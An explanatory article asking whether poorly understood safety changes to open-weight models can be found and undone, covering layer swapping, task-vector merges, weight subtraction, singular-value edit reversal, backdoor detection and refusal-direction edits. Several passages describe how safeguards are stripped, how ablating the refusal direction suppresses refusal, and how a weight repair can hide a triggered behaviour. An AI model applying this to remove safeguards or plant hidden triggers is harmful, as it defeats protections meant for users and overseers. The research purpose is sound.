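# Do Unexplained Safety Changes Become Liabilities Once a Model's Weights Are Public?

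## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing one, a developer will usually make safety modifications, which are changes that make harmful output less likely, either by training the model further or by editing its weights directly. Some of these modifications are opaque, meaning that they work well in tests but the developer cannot explain which internal steps make them work. The worry is that an opaque modification becomes a liability once the weights are public, because outsiders can search for it and undo it, and a developer who never understood it has no good way to judge how long it will last.

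*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) reports a real case of an unexplained safety change. The researchers started with two versions of the same language model, one with extra training on safe answers in English and the other with extra training in a language such as Korean. The second version gave harmful answers more readily. When they copied some of the first version's layers into it, it gave fewer harmful answers without any further training. They chose what to copy by measuring how much training had changed the weights in each part. That is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't explain why parts trained on English examples should make a model refuse a request in Korean. A developer could make the same kind of change to its own model and then publish the weights.

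### What a downloader holds

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn input into output. The models in Shin and Hwang's experiments have about eight billion of them, and training sets their values; nobody writes them by hand. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the weights come in layers stacked one after another. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If $h^l$ is the vector entering layer $l$, then, slightly simplified,

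$$h^{l+1} = h^l + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h^l) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(h^l)$$

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Since all the layers read from and add to one vector, researchers can look for directions in it, which are fixed patterns of numbers that correlate with some property of the text or of the answer the model is about to give.

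Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which the model declines harmful requests. This teaches the model to refuse but does not necessarily remove the capabilities it would use to comply.

Someone who uses a model through a website sends text and gets text back. The company's computers run the model, often with separate filters that screen requests and answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) orders levels of access from this hosted use, through services that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines, to weights anyone can download. Customers of a fine-tuning service can already change a model's behaviour quite deeply, but the provider can still watch what they do and revoke their access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines' statement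 on releasing its Inkling models, treats this difference as decisive.

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer supervise how that copy is used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how a downloader can switch off any outside filter, retrain the model, edit its weights, or steer its internal activations while it runs. Any change to the weights or activations after release counts as tampering, even if it is not hostile. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

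A downloader can also compare versions of a model. Developers often publish several, and one may be a public twin, the same model without the safety modification. Subtracting the twin's weights from the modified model's weights shows every weight that changed. Shin and Hwang use much the same subtraction (fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning, known as a task vector) to decide which layers to copy.

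A developer cannot roll back a model once its weights are public. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than three million times a month. A fix reaches only the people who choose to install it, and the developer cannot see who is misusing the old version.

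One person who strips out a safeguard can share the tampered copy with everyone else, so the worry can hold even though most downloaders have neither the skill nor the motive to do this themselves, and doing it to a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

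### Three degrees of understanding

"Nobody knows why it works" can mean several things. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how neural networks arrive at their outputs, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing the mechanism well enough to predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. They also distinguish shallow descriptions of a component, which connect it only to inputs or outputs, from deeper ones that include the causes and effects in between. This suggests three degrees of understanding for safety modifications.

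At the lowest level of explanation, the developer has test scores from before and after the change and a record of what it did to the weights, but no account of how the change affects the model.

At the middle degree, the developer knows which parts of the network affect the output. Finding those parts is called localisation, and the convincing way to do it is to change the network's activations and observe the result. Researchers run a model on "the capital of France is", replace one internal activation with its value from "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that activation carries something the answer depends on, but researchers still don't know how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. Finding that an activation correlates with a concept isn't enough to reach this degree, because a network can hold information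 it never uses.

The highest degree is knowing the intermediate steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a causal chain with no unexplained gaps, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites a similar distinction in the philosophy of science between models of a system's causal structure and merely descriptive ones. The clear examples come from very small models. Researchers eventually found that one of these, a transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), was using a Fourier transform.

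Layer swaps belong at the bottom of this scale. The developer knows which layers it replaced but not why the behaviour changed, which may depend on a small part of the new layers or on how they interact with the old ones. Concept erasure methods, which stop a model from producing a chosen style, object or kind of image, vary in how well their effects are understood. Some train the concept away, and their effects are no better explained than those of a layer swap. Others edit components identified through intervention experiments, which puts them at the middle degree. That placement may be doubtful, because Sharkey and colleagues concluded in 2025 that work on editing knowledge in language models had not yet found the right components to intervene on.

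Edits to the refusal direction rank higher than either. This is the direction in the residual stream along which requests a model refuses differ from those it answers. Removing it suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, so its causal role is clear. Researchers are also beginning to understand some of the intermediate steps. *Minionese* (2026) traces the research from a single direction, to families of directions, to evidence that a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. There are still gaps. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that refusal depends on perceived harm in two of the four models it compares and on broader moral content in a third, while the fourth is unclear. This knowledge is partial and varies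 by model, but it is much more than anyone has for a layer swap.

Under a strict definition, nearly every safety modification in use is opaque to some extent, so the useful comparisons are between better-understood and less-understood changes.

### Four claims inside the worry

The worry combines four claims, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject the others.

The worry depends first on outsiders being able to locate poorly understood changes more easily than well understood ones. A natural test is to give researchers modified weights without telling them what changed, and see which kind of change they find faster. The two kinds would have to match in size and spread, or the test would mostly measure those differences. The test should also be run both with and without access to an otherwise identical public model that lacks the change. With that model, researchers can find every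 changed weight by subtraction, so the developer's understanding would make little difference to locating them. The differences that matter might still be easier to identify when the change is poorly understood, and identifying them is much harder than subtraction when fine-tuning has slightly changed billions of weights.

Finding a change and reversing it are separate problems. A downloader may undo a change by retraining the model without ever finding where it was made, or may locate it precisely and still be unable to restore an ability that is truly gone. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the question is how much data, computation and expertise this takes. To support the claim that opaque changes are easier to reverse, evidence would have to show that they take less of these to undo than better understood changes to the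 same starting model, and that the model remains useful afterwards. The test would need to include several kinds of tampering, because a safeguard can withstand one method and fail against another. Where an unprotected twin of the model is already public, a downloader can simply use the twin.

The worry's central claim is that the developer's ignorance causes the weakness. If two developers published identical weights, but only one had a full explanation of its safeguard, an attacker working from the files alone would find both equally easy to break. Ignorance can therefore matter only through its effect on what a developer does. A developer who doesn't understand a safeguard may pick a weaker change, or miss the test that would have exposed the flaw. The claim can be tested by checking whether developers who understand more go on to build safeguards that last longer. Casper and colleagues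 suggest, for example, using a mechanistic understanding of models that never learned a dangerous subject to design better training methods for models that did. Showing that such methods outlast existing ones, while reducing the model's general abilities by the same amount, would support the claim.

The worry also depends on what attackers know. By Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, someone who only wants to disable a safeguard may need much less of it than someone trying to build a lasting one, because knowing which part to disturb could be enough.

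The last and strongest claim is that the modification makes the released model worse than it would have been otherwise. Easy removal does not establish this, because a downloader who strips out the modification only recovers the model that the developer would otherwise have published, while everyone who leaves it in place has a safer one. To do net harm, the modification would need some further bad effect, such as damaging the model in another way, pointing attackers towards the dangerous ability, or giving the developer enough false confidence to publish a model that it would otherwise have held back.

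Testing this requires comparing models after tampering as well as before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes the same position on open-weight models generally, asking for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning. Thinking Machines ran roughly this kind of test when it fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and compared them with open-weight models already in circulation. That comparison addresses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. To find out whether the safety modification itself adds risk, researchers would need to compare the modified model with an otherwise identical unmodified one. Testing the false-confidence version of the worry would also require evidence about how developers decide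 what to release.

### The rival explanation

Safeguards might fail once a model's weights are public for simpler reasons, whether or not anyone understands how they work. A change may be easy to undo because it is small, because it sits in one place, or because it leaves the dangerous ability intact. Each of these can be true without the others. A change can be small in total yet spread over every layer, or large and confined to a single layer, and in either case the model may or may not retain the dangerous ability.

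Sharkey and colleagues give reasons to take this account seriously. They cite work suggesting that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to what a model already has and can mask an ability without removing it. If so, refusal training would be easy to undo no matter how well anyone understood it.

The two explanations often predict the same outcome, which makes it easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

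| Change to the model | Prediction if lack of understanding is the cause | Prediction if the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood, but small, confined or leaving the ability intact | Harder to undo | Easy to undo |
| Poorly understood, but large, spread out and removing the ability | Easy to undo | Harder to undo |
| Poorly understood, and small, confined or leaving the ability intact | Easy to undo | Easy to undo |
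| Well understood, and large, spread out and removing the ability | Harder to undo | Harder to undo |

A layer swap is probably a poorly understood change that leaves the ability intact, so its failure would fit both explanations. Safeguards that act through a refusal direction are more informative, since people understand them comparatively well and they may leave the model's knowledge intact. The closest candidate for a poorly understood change that affects the ability itself is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Although this doesn't modify a finished model, it is a useful comparison because nobody can trace step by step how the resulting network differs, yet the ability may never have formed.

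Both explanations could also be partly right. A developer who cannot see how a model produces harmful answers may settle for whatever lowers the test scores, and shallow changes are often the easiest way to do that. Ignorance would then be an indirect cause, and the remedy would depend on whether understanding leads developers to make deeper changes or only to describe shallow ones better.

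## How does a layer swap add safety, and can outsiders find it in the weights?

Layer swapping depends on models fine-tuned from the same starting weights staying compatible. Although there is no obvious reason why a mixture of two networks' weights should work, it often does, especially when the two share part of their training, as *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) notes in its review of earlier work.

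### Building the swapped model

Shin and Hwang started from two public models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 2,000 English examples of safe answers, which gave them a safety expert. They fine-tuned other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, which gave them a language expert for each. Each expert then has a task vector relative to the starting model (the base):

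$$v^{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad v^{\text{lang}} = \theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

A task vector has one number for every weight in the model. Adding all of the safety vector to the base model gives back the safety expert, and adding a fraction of it gives a model between the two.

The next step is to decide which expert should supply each part of the new model. Shin and Hwang split every layer $l$ into its attention part and its MLP, and measured how far each part $m$ had moved compared with the size of its original weights:

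$$n_{l,m} = \frac{\lVert v_{l,m} \rVert}{\lVert \theta^{\text{base}}_{l,m} \rVert}$$

Dividing each $n_{l,m}$ by the sum over the whole model gives $p_{l,m}$, the share of an expert's total change that falls in that part. They then calculated the difference between the two experts' shares, $d_{l,m} = p^{\text{safe}}_{l,m} - p^{\text{lang}}_{l,m}$. Where $d$ was above 0.001, they copied the part from the safety expert, and where it was below −0.001, they kept the language expert's part. In between, they used a 50/50 average of the two. The threshold is low compared with the average share, which is about 0.016 because Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and so 64 parts. In a second version of the method, they made the same choice for whole layers.

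A toy model with three layers and two weights in each shows how this works.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Safety expert | (3, 4.1) | (4.3, 3) | (0.1, 5) |
| Language expert | (3.6, 4) | (4, 3.2) | (0, 5.2) |
| Share of the safety expert's change | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of the language expert's change | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Swapped model | (3.6, 4) | (4.3, 3) | (0.05, 5.1) |

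Layer 1 comes from the language expert, layer 2 from the safety expert, and layer 3 is the average of the two. The language expert's weights moved twice as far overall, but this doesn't affect the result because the rule compares shares.

### What the swap achieved

Shin and Hwang tested the models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in many languages, and had two other AI models judge whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the language expert and from the model with whole layers swapped. The first number in each pair comes from a judge built on Google's Gemma 3, and the second comes from Qwen3Guard.

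| | Llama, language expert | Llama, after swap | Qwen, language expert | Qwen, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 57.9 / 54.8 | 12.8 / 11.8 | 44.6 / 40.1 | 6.4 / 6.8 |
| Bengali | 50.0 / 36.9 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 26.3 / 15.7 |
| Swahili | 58.5 / 17.8 | 48.8 / 13.6 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 74.3 / 29.9 |
| Telugu | 49.3 / 41.8 | 32.6 / 24.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 45.5 / 33.7 |

In Korean, the swap more than made up for the safety lost in language training. It left the model safer than the original Llama, which gave unsafe answers to 37.8% of the requests according to the first judge. The swap also worked much better than training a single model on the Korean and safety examples together, which left 37.1% of answers unsafe. General ability hardly changed. On Llama, the swapped models' average scores on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics were within about a point and a half of the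 language experts' scores.

The swap did not help Qwen in Swahili, and both judges rated the whole-layer version slightly worse. The most likely reason is that the safety expert had no Swahili safety gains to transfer. The first judge rated 75.8% of the expert's Swahili answers unsafe, compared with 72.9% for the original Qwen model. The Swahili numbers are also the least reliable. The two judges rated 58.5% and 17.8% of the same Llama answers unsafe. When Shin and Hwang checked the judges against human labels on 50 prompts per language, the judges matched the labels only 64% and 70% of the time in Swahili, compared with 88% and 100% in Korean.

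### Choosing layers without knowing what they do

The selection rule uses no information about what a layer computes, so it would work the same way if the safety expert were a chess expert. Shin and Hwang observe that safety training changed Llama's middle layers most, while Korean training changed the top and bottom layers most, and they take this as a sign that safety emerges at intermediate depths. But a layer can change a lot without having much effect on behaviour, and the pattern was less clear for Bengali, for Swahili and on Qwen.

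Two of the paper's own results suggest that the sizes of the weight changes don't explain much. The first involves an older method that ignores size, taking a fixed block of layers at the top and bottom from the language expert and the rest from the safety expert. On Llama, this left 31.5% of answers unsafe on average by the first judge, against 31.4% for the new rule. The new rule did better by the second judge (18.7% against 21.2%) and won 14 of 20 comparisons, so measuring size may help a little. The second result comes from blending the two experts in Bengali. Raising the safety expert's share from 50% to 70% made Llama slightly safer, with unsafe answers falling from 22.3% to 21.0%, but on Qwen they rose from 14.6% to 19.1%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how far the weights had moved.

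A related method uses the direction of a change instead of its size. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, set out to repair the damage that ordinary fine-tuning can do to a model's safeguards. For each layer $i$ they subtract the unaligned base model from the aligned chat model, and treat the difference as a guide to what safety training does to the weights:

$$V^i = W^i_{\text{aligned}} - W^i_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C^i = \frac{V^i V^{i\top}}{\lVert V^i \rVert_F}$$

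Multiplying the fine-tuning update $\Delta W^i_f$ by $C^i$ projects it onto the space that $V^i$ defines. The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is near 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they are at right angles. Layers whose similarity is below a threshold are blended with the matching layers of a safety-trained model, and the rest stay as they are.

After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 28.3% of the requests in one benchmark. SafeMERGE reduced this to 8.8%, and mathematics accuracy stayed at about 78%. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by distance instead, harmful answers fell only to 17.4% and accuracy dropped to 42.1%. Qwen-2 showed the same pattern. Their explanation is that distance doesn't distinguish how much a layer changed from whether it changed in an unsafe direction. Shin and Hwang's rule differs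 from the distance rule tested here because it compares two experts' shares, but the result is a good reason to doubt that the size of a change alone identifies the layers that matter for safety.

Direction is better evidence than size, but it doesn't explain how the model comes to refuse. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models also includes more than safety because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, companies usually train helpfulness and harmlessness together. Their method, RESTA, avoids this by comparing the safe model with a copy they deliberately trained to answer harmful questions. The difference between those two is a safety vector, and they add a scaled version of it to all the weights of the model that needs repair, without selecting layers.

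On Llama 2, RESTA cut unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% on average after fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after fine-tuning of all the weights. Task performance fell by an average of 2.4% and 0.5%, respectively. A vector derived from English examples also worked in Vietnamese, where it cut unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4% with the add-on type of fine-tuning. Shin and Hwang found the same cross-language effect, and RESTA explains it no better. The experiment shows that the vector as a whole causes safer answers, but the vector has as many numbers as the model has weights, and RESTA does not identify which of them make the answers safer.

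Developers could choose parts by their measured effect on behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) proposes this for combining models with different abilities. It scores each attention head and neuron by the effect of patching its weights, and each expert model then contributes more to the parts where it scores high. A developer who built a safety merge this way would have the middle degree of understanding, because the choice would rest on interventions. Outsiders would still receive the same kind of file, a set of weights in which some parts came from a donor.

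### What subtraction reveals

Suppose a developer publishes the swapped toy model, and a downloader also has one of the models it came from. Subtracting that model's weights from the released model's weights gives the following.

| Model subtracted | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language expert (the public twin) | (0, 0) | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.05, −0.1) |
| Safety expert (the donor) | (0.6, −0.1) | (0, 0) | (−0.05, 0.1) |
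| Base model | (0.6, 0) | (0.3, 0) | (0.05, 0.1) |

A downloader who has the twin can see that the developer left layer 1 alone and exactly how much the other two layers changed. A downloader who has the donor can see from the zeros that layer 2 is a straight copy, and one who has both models can work out that layer 3 is halfway between them. A public twin therefore fully reveals where a layer swap was made. Some safeguards, such as a defence called Fool's Gold, fail altogether if a twin exists.

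Comparing the swapped model with the base model reveals much less. Every layer differs, because language training and the swap both changed the weights, and subtraction alone cannot separate the two changes. In practice, outsiders may most often have only the base model for comparison. The usual starting models are public, and people had published more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone by July 2025, but a developer who builds a swap does not need to publish either expert.

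Even a perfect record of where each weight came from doesn't show what the weight does. In the toy model, the subtraction table would be identical whether layer 2 produced all of the extra refusals, layer 3 produced them all, or the effect needed both. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*. They merged a safety-trained model with one trained for reasoning, using a method that takes every weight unaltered from one parent or the other. Anyone with both parents could therefore label nearly every weight by origin. The merged model scored better than either parent on all seven safety benchmarks, but those labels don't explain why.

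The location of a weight change can also mislead. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, repaired another language model by changing a small set of 130,188 weights. The researchers then searched for new values for those same weights and found some that kept the measured benefit but also made the model produce an unrequested marker whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Someone who compared either version with the original would find changes in the same places, and both versions would do well on a test of the repair.

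Subtracting one model's weights from the other's isn't enough to learn what the change does. That usually requires running both models on text and comparing them. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reviews this kind of work, known as model diffing, and notes evidence that a fine-tuned model shares many of its internal features with the model it came from. This makes the comparison easier, since most of what an outsider sees will be common to both models. Narrow training may be especially easy to spot, judging by the finding stated in the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

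### Breaking a matrix into its strongest parts

Several of these methods use singular value decomposition, which also makes it possible to look for an edit without an original to compare. It rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

A piece is a column vector $u$ times a row vector $v$, both of length one, multiplied by a singular value $\sigma$ that sets its strength. Each piece responds to one input direction and writes one output direction. The strongest piece comes first.

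A rank-one edit adds a single piece of this form to a matrix. If the edit is strong, it stands out. Take a very simple original matrix and add an edit made of threes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The original has two singular values of 1. The edited matrix has singular values of 7 and 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=7\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

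Someone who has only the edited matrix can see that one piece is far stronger than the other and guess that it contains the edit. Deleting that piece removes the edit, but it also removes the part of the original that pointed in the same direction, leaving a matrix of halves instead of the original. This tiny example loses one of the original's two pieces. A real weight matrix has thousands of pieces, so deleting a few does much less damage.

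The decomposition is most informative when the original model is available. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtracted base models from fine-tuned ones, decomposed the differences, and found that the strongest directions corresponded to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. They tested this on models with backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that switch off the model's refusals. In eight of nine setups, monitoring those directions caught at least 93% of responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. On models that had been through unlearning, it caught between 36% and 95% of responses on the supposedly forgotten topics, and for some of these models the same directions could be used to partly restore the knowledge.

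They also examined ordinary chat models. They ran a million transcripts through each model, collected the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had another AI model summarise what those texts had in common. For Llama 3.1 8B, the summaries for 67 directions (5.5%) mentioned refusal. So a downloader with the base model can get a rough idea of which changes relate to safety, even if the developer never worked it out. But the method can only reveal behaviours that appear in the transcripts, and summarising the texts that activate a direction falls well short of explaining the mechanism.

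When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without the base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Finding and reversing an edit with no original

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They were concerned about malicious editing, in which someone plants a false fact in a model and passes the model on. They worked mainly with ROME, an editing method that uses intervention experiments to find the MLP layers a model relies on to recall facts, then makes a rank-one edit to one matrix there. After such an edit, a model that used to complete "The headquarter of Hellenic Army is in" with "Athens" might say "Glasgow". Youssef and colleagues assumed that an investigator has the edited model but not the original matrix, the prompt or any other information about the edit.

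To recover the planted answer, they trained the rest of the model to produce it from the edited matrix, using 600 edits whose answers they knew. On new edits, across four models and two variants of the editing method, this recovered the planted answer in 88% to just over 99% of cases, and in at least 85% when the edits concerned types of fact missing from the training set. They attribute this mainly to overfitting, in which the edit makes the new answer far too prominent in the weights. However, all the training edits were made to the same original matrix, so an outsider who had never had that matrix could not easily produce them.

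Reversing the edit requires no training. Youssef and colleagues deleted the strongest components of the edited matrix and checked whether the model then predicted the same next word as the original model.

| Model | Original answer back after deleting the strongest piece | Best result after deleting several | Planted answer still given at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94.5% | 1% |
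| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 26% |

In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, much as in the two-by-two example. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the strongest pieces. Removing a planted answer was generally easier than restoring the right one, as the example suggests. The reversed Llama 3 did as well as the edited version on six general language tasks, so the deletions caused no obvious damage elsewhere. The best results come from trying different numbers of deletions and comparing each result with the original model's answers, which an investigator without that model could not do. However, the scores vary little near the best setting, so lacking the original model probably matters less than it might seem.

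The investigator also has to know which matrix to look at. In the two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, an edit made the rows of the matrix much more alike, by a factor of more than 175 in one case, which revealed the edit. Llama 3 showed no such increase. A second test worked on all three models: deleting the strongest pieces of the matrix one by one changed the model's output more often if the matrix had been edited. The gap was modest on Llama 3, with an average of 1.84 different outputs for edited weights and 1.36 for unedited ones. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions increased the largest singular values and hardly changed the rest. Unusually strong pieces might therefore be a sign of ordinary training.

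How easily an edit can be traced and reversed depends heavily on the editing method. Youssef and colleagues repeated the tracing test on AlphaEdit, a newer method that edits several matrices and confines its changes to directions that barely affect the model's other knowledge. Accuracy fell to between 2% and 3%. They could still restore the original answer 81% of the time in GPT2-XL and 64% of the time in Llama 3, but only by deleting hundreds or thousands of pieces instead of a handful. AlphaEdit was designed to protect other facts, and making edits hard to trace seems to have been a side effect. MEMIT, which spreads an edit over five matrices, was also harder to reverse on Qwen2.5, with a 55% success rate.

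Deleting the strongest pieces removes every edit in a matrix, including any worth keeping. In September 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* that more precise reversal is possible, also without access to the original model. They trained adjustable gates that shrink individual entries within the strongest pieces. The training aimed to move the model's answers about chosen facts towards those that full deletion would give, while changing everything else as little as possible.

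Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. On Llama 3, 76% of the targeted facts went back to the original answer and 84% of the other edits survived. Deleting the strongest pieces would have preserved only 31% of the other edits. Edits spread over several layers were harder to separate, and with MEMIT the two figures fell to 59% and 55%. Simply editing the chosen facts a second time preserved the other edits better than the new method on this dataset, but mostly worse on another. The new method also needs a list of the edited facts. They assume that someone has already detected these, and leave open what happens when the detection is wrong.

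### From edited facts to safeguards

All of this reversal work concerns facts, and it is presented as a defence against malicious editing. The arithmetic is the same whoever does it, so the methods could in principle work on safety edits too, but this is an inference and may not hold. A factual edit pushes a model towards one answer to one question, which is why that answer becomes so prominent in the weights. A safety modification is meant to change the response to a huge range of requests, so it may have no single planted output to recover, and a matching next word would be a poor test of whether someone had reversed it.

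These methods are especially poorly suited to finding a layer swap, which replaces whole matrices with ones from ordinary fine-tuning or with averages of two such matrices. There is no reason to expect the change to be rank-one, and no obvious reason to expect the new matrix to look abnormal by itself. Without the twin or the donor, an outsider would probably find a layer swap harder to locate than a ROME edit.

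If that is right, it counts against the first part of the worry, that outsiders can locate poorly understood changes more easily than well understood ones. ROME edits are better understood than layer swaps because they rest on intervention experiments, yet they are the ones that show up in a single matrix. AlphaEdit belongs to the same family of methods as ROME and is much harder to trace. How easily outsiders can find a change seems to depend on whether it is concentrated in a few strong directions. The comparison between ROME edits and layer swaps is loose, since no one has matched them for size and spread, and ROME edits serve a different purpose.

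There appears to be no published test of reversing a safety layer swap, with or without the original models. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested a different kind of weight-space correction and reports that removing less than half of it undid all of its effect on behaviour. Someone who downloads a model may therefore not need to find every changed weight, but how much of a layer swap they would have to undo is unknown.

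The factual results should carry over more readily to edits of the refusal direction, which are also rank-one changes to the matrices they touch.

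## How do refusal-direction edits work, and do they survive release?

Edits to the refusal direction begin with a measurement of the model's internal activations, which anyone who downloads the weights can record. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, note the residual stream at one layer and token position, and average the vectors in each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

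$$r^l = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^l(x)$$

Averaging across a set of requests removes most of what is specific to each one, such as its topic, and keeps what they have in common.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of several thousand, and three requests of each kind gave these vectors.

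| | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | (4, 4) | (5, 3) | (6, 5) | (5, 4) |
| Harmless requests | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |

The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaled to length one, it is (0.6, 0.8). Along that direction, the average harmful request is at 6.2 and the average harmless one is at 1.2. Adding (3, 4) to the second harmless request moves it to (5, 3), the original position of the second harmful request. If the later layers use this position to determine whether the model refuses, the model should now refuse this harmless request.

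Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga for physical health, Gemma 7B refused and replied that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

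The measurement gives a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates by intervening on them and kept one that controlled refusal well and had little effect on other behaviour. But the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the averages alone cannot separate a signal that a request is harmful from a signal that the model is about to refuse it.

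### Rank-one safety injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used the same direction for protection. Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $x$, the edited matrix outputs $Wx$ plus a vector of size $\alpha\,\bar{w}^\top x$ along the refusal direction. The factor $\bar{w}^\top x$ is the average of the entries of $Wx$, which has no obvious connection to harm, so too high an $\alpha$ would make the model refuse harmless requests as well.

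Abu Shairah and colleagues tested the edit on nine safety-trained models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The table shows five of them before and after the edit. The last column is the success rate of one set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
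| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

Six of the nine models already refused more than 95% of the plain harmful requests, so the jailbreak results are a better test of the method. The side effects were largest in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which failed to answer 1.4% of harmless requests before the edit and 8.6% after it. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly changed by less than a point. The largest drop was 4.4 points, for the same model on a test of yes-or-no questions.

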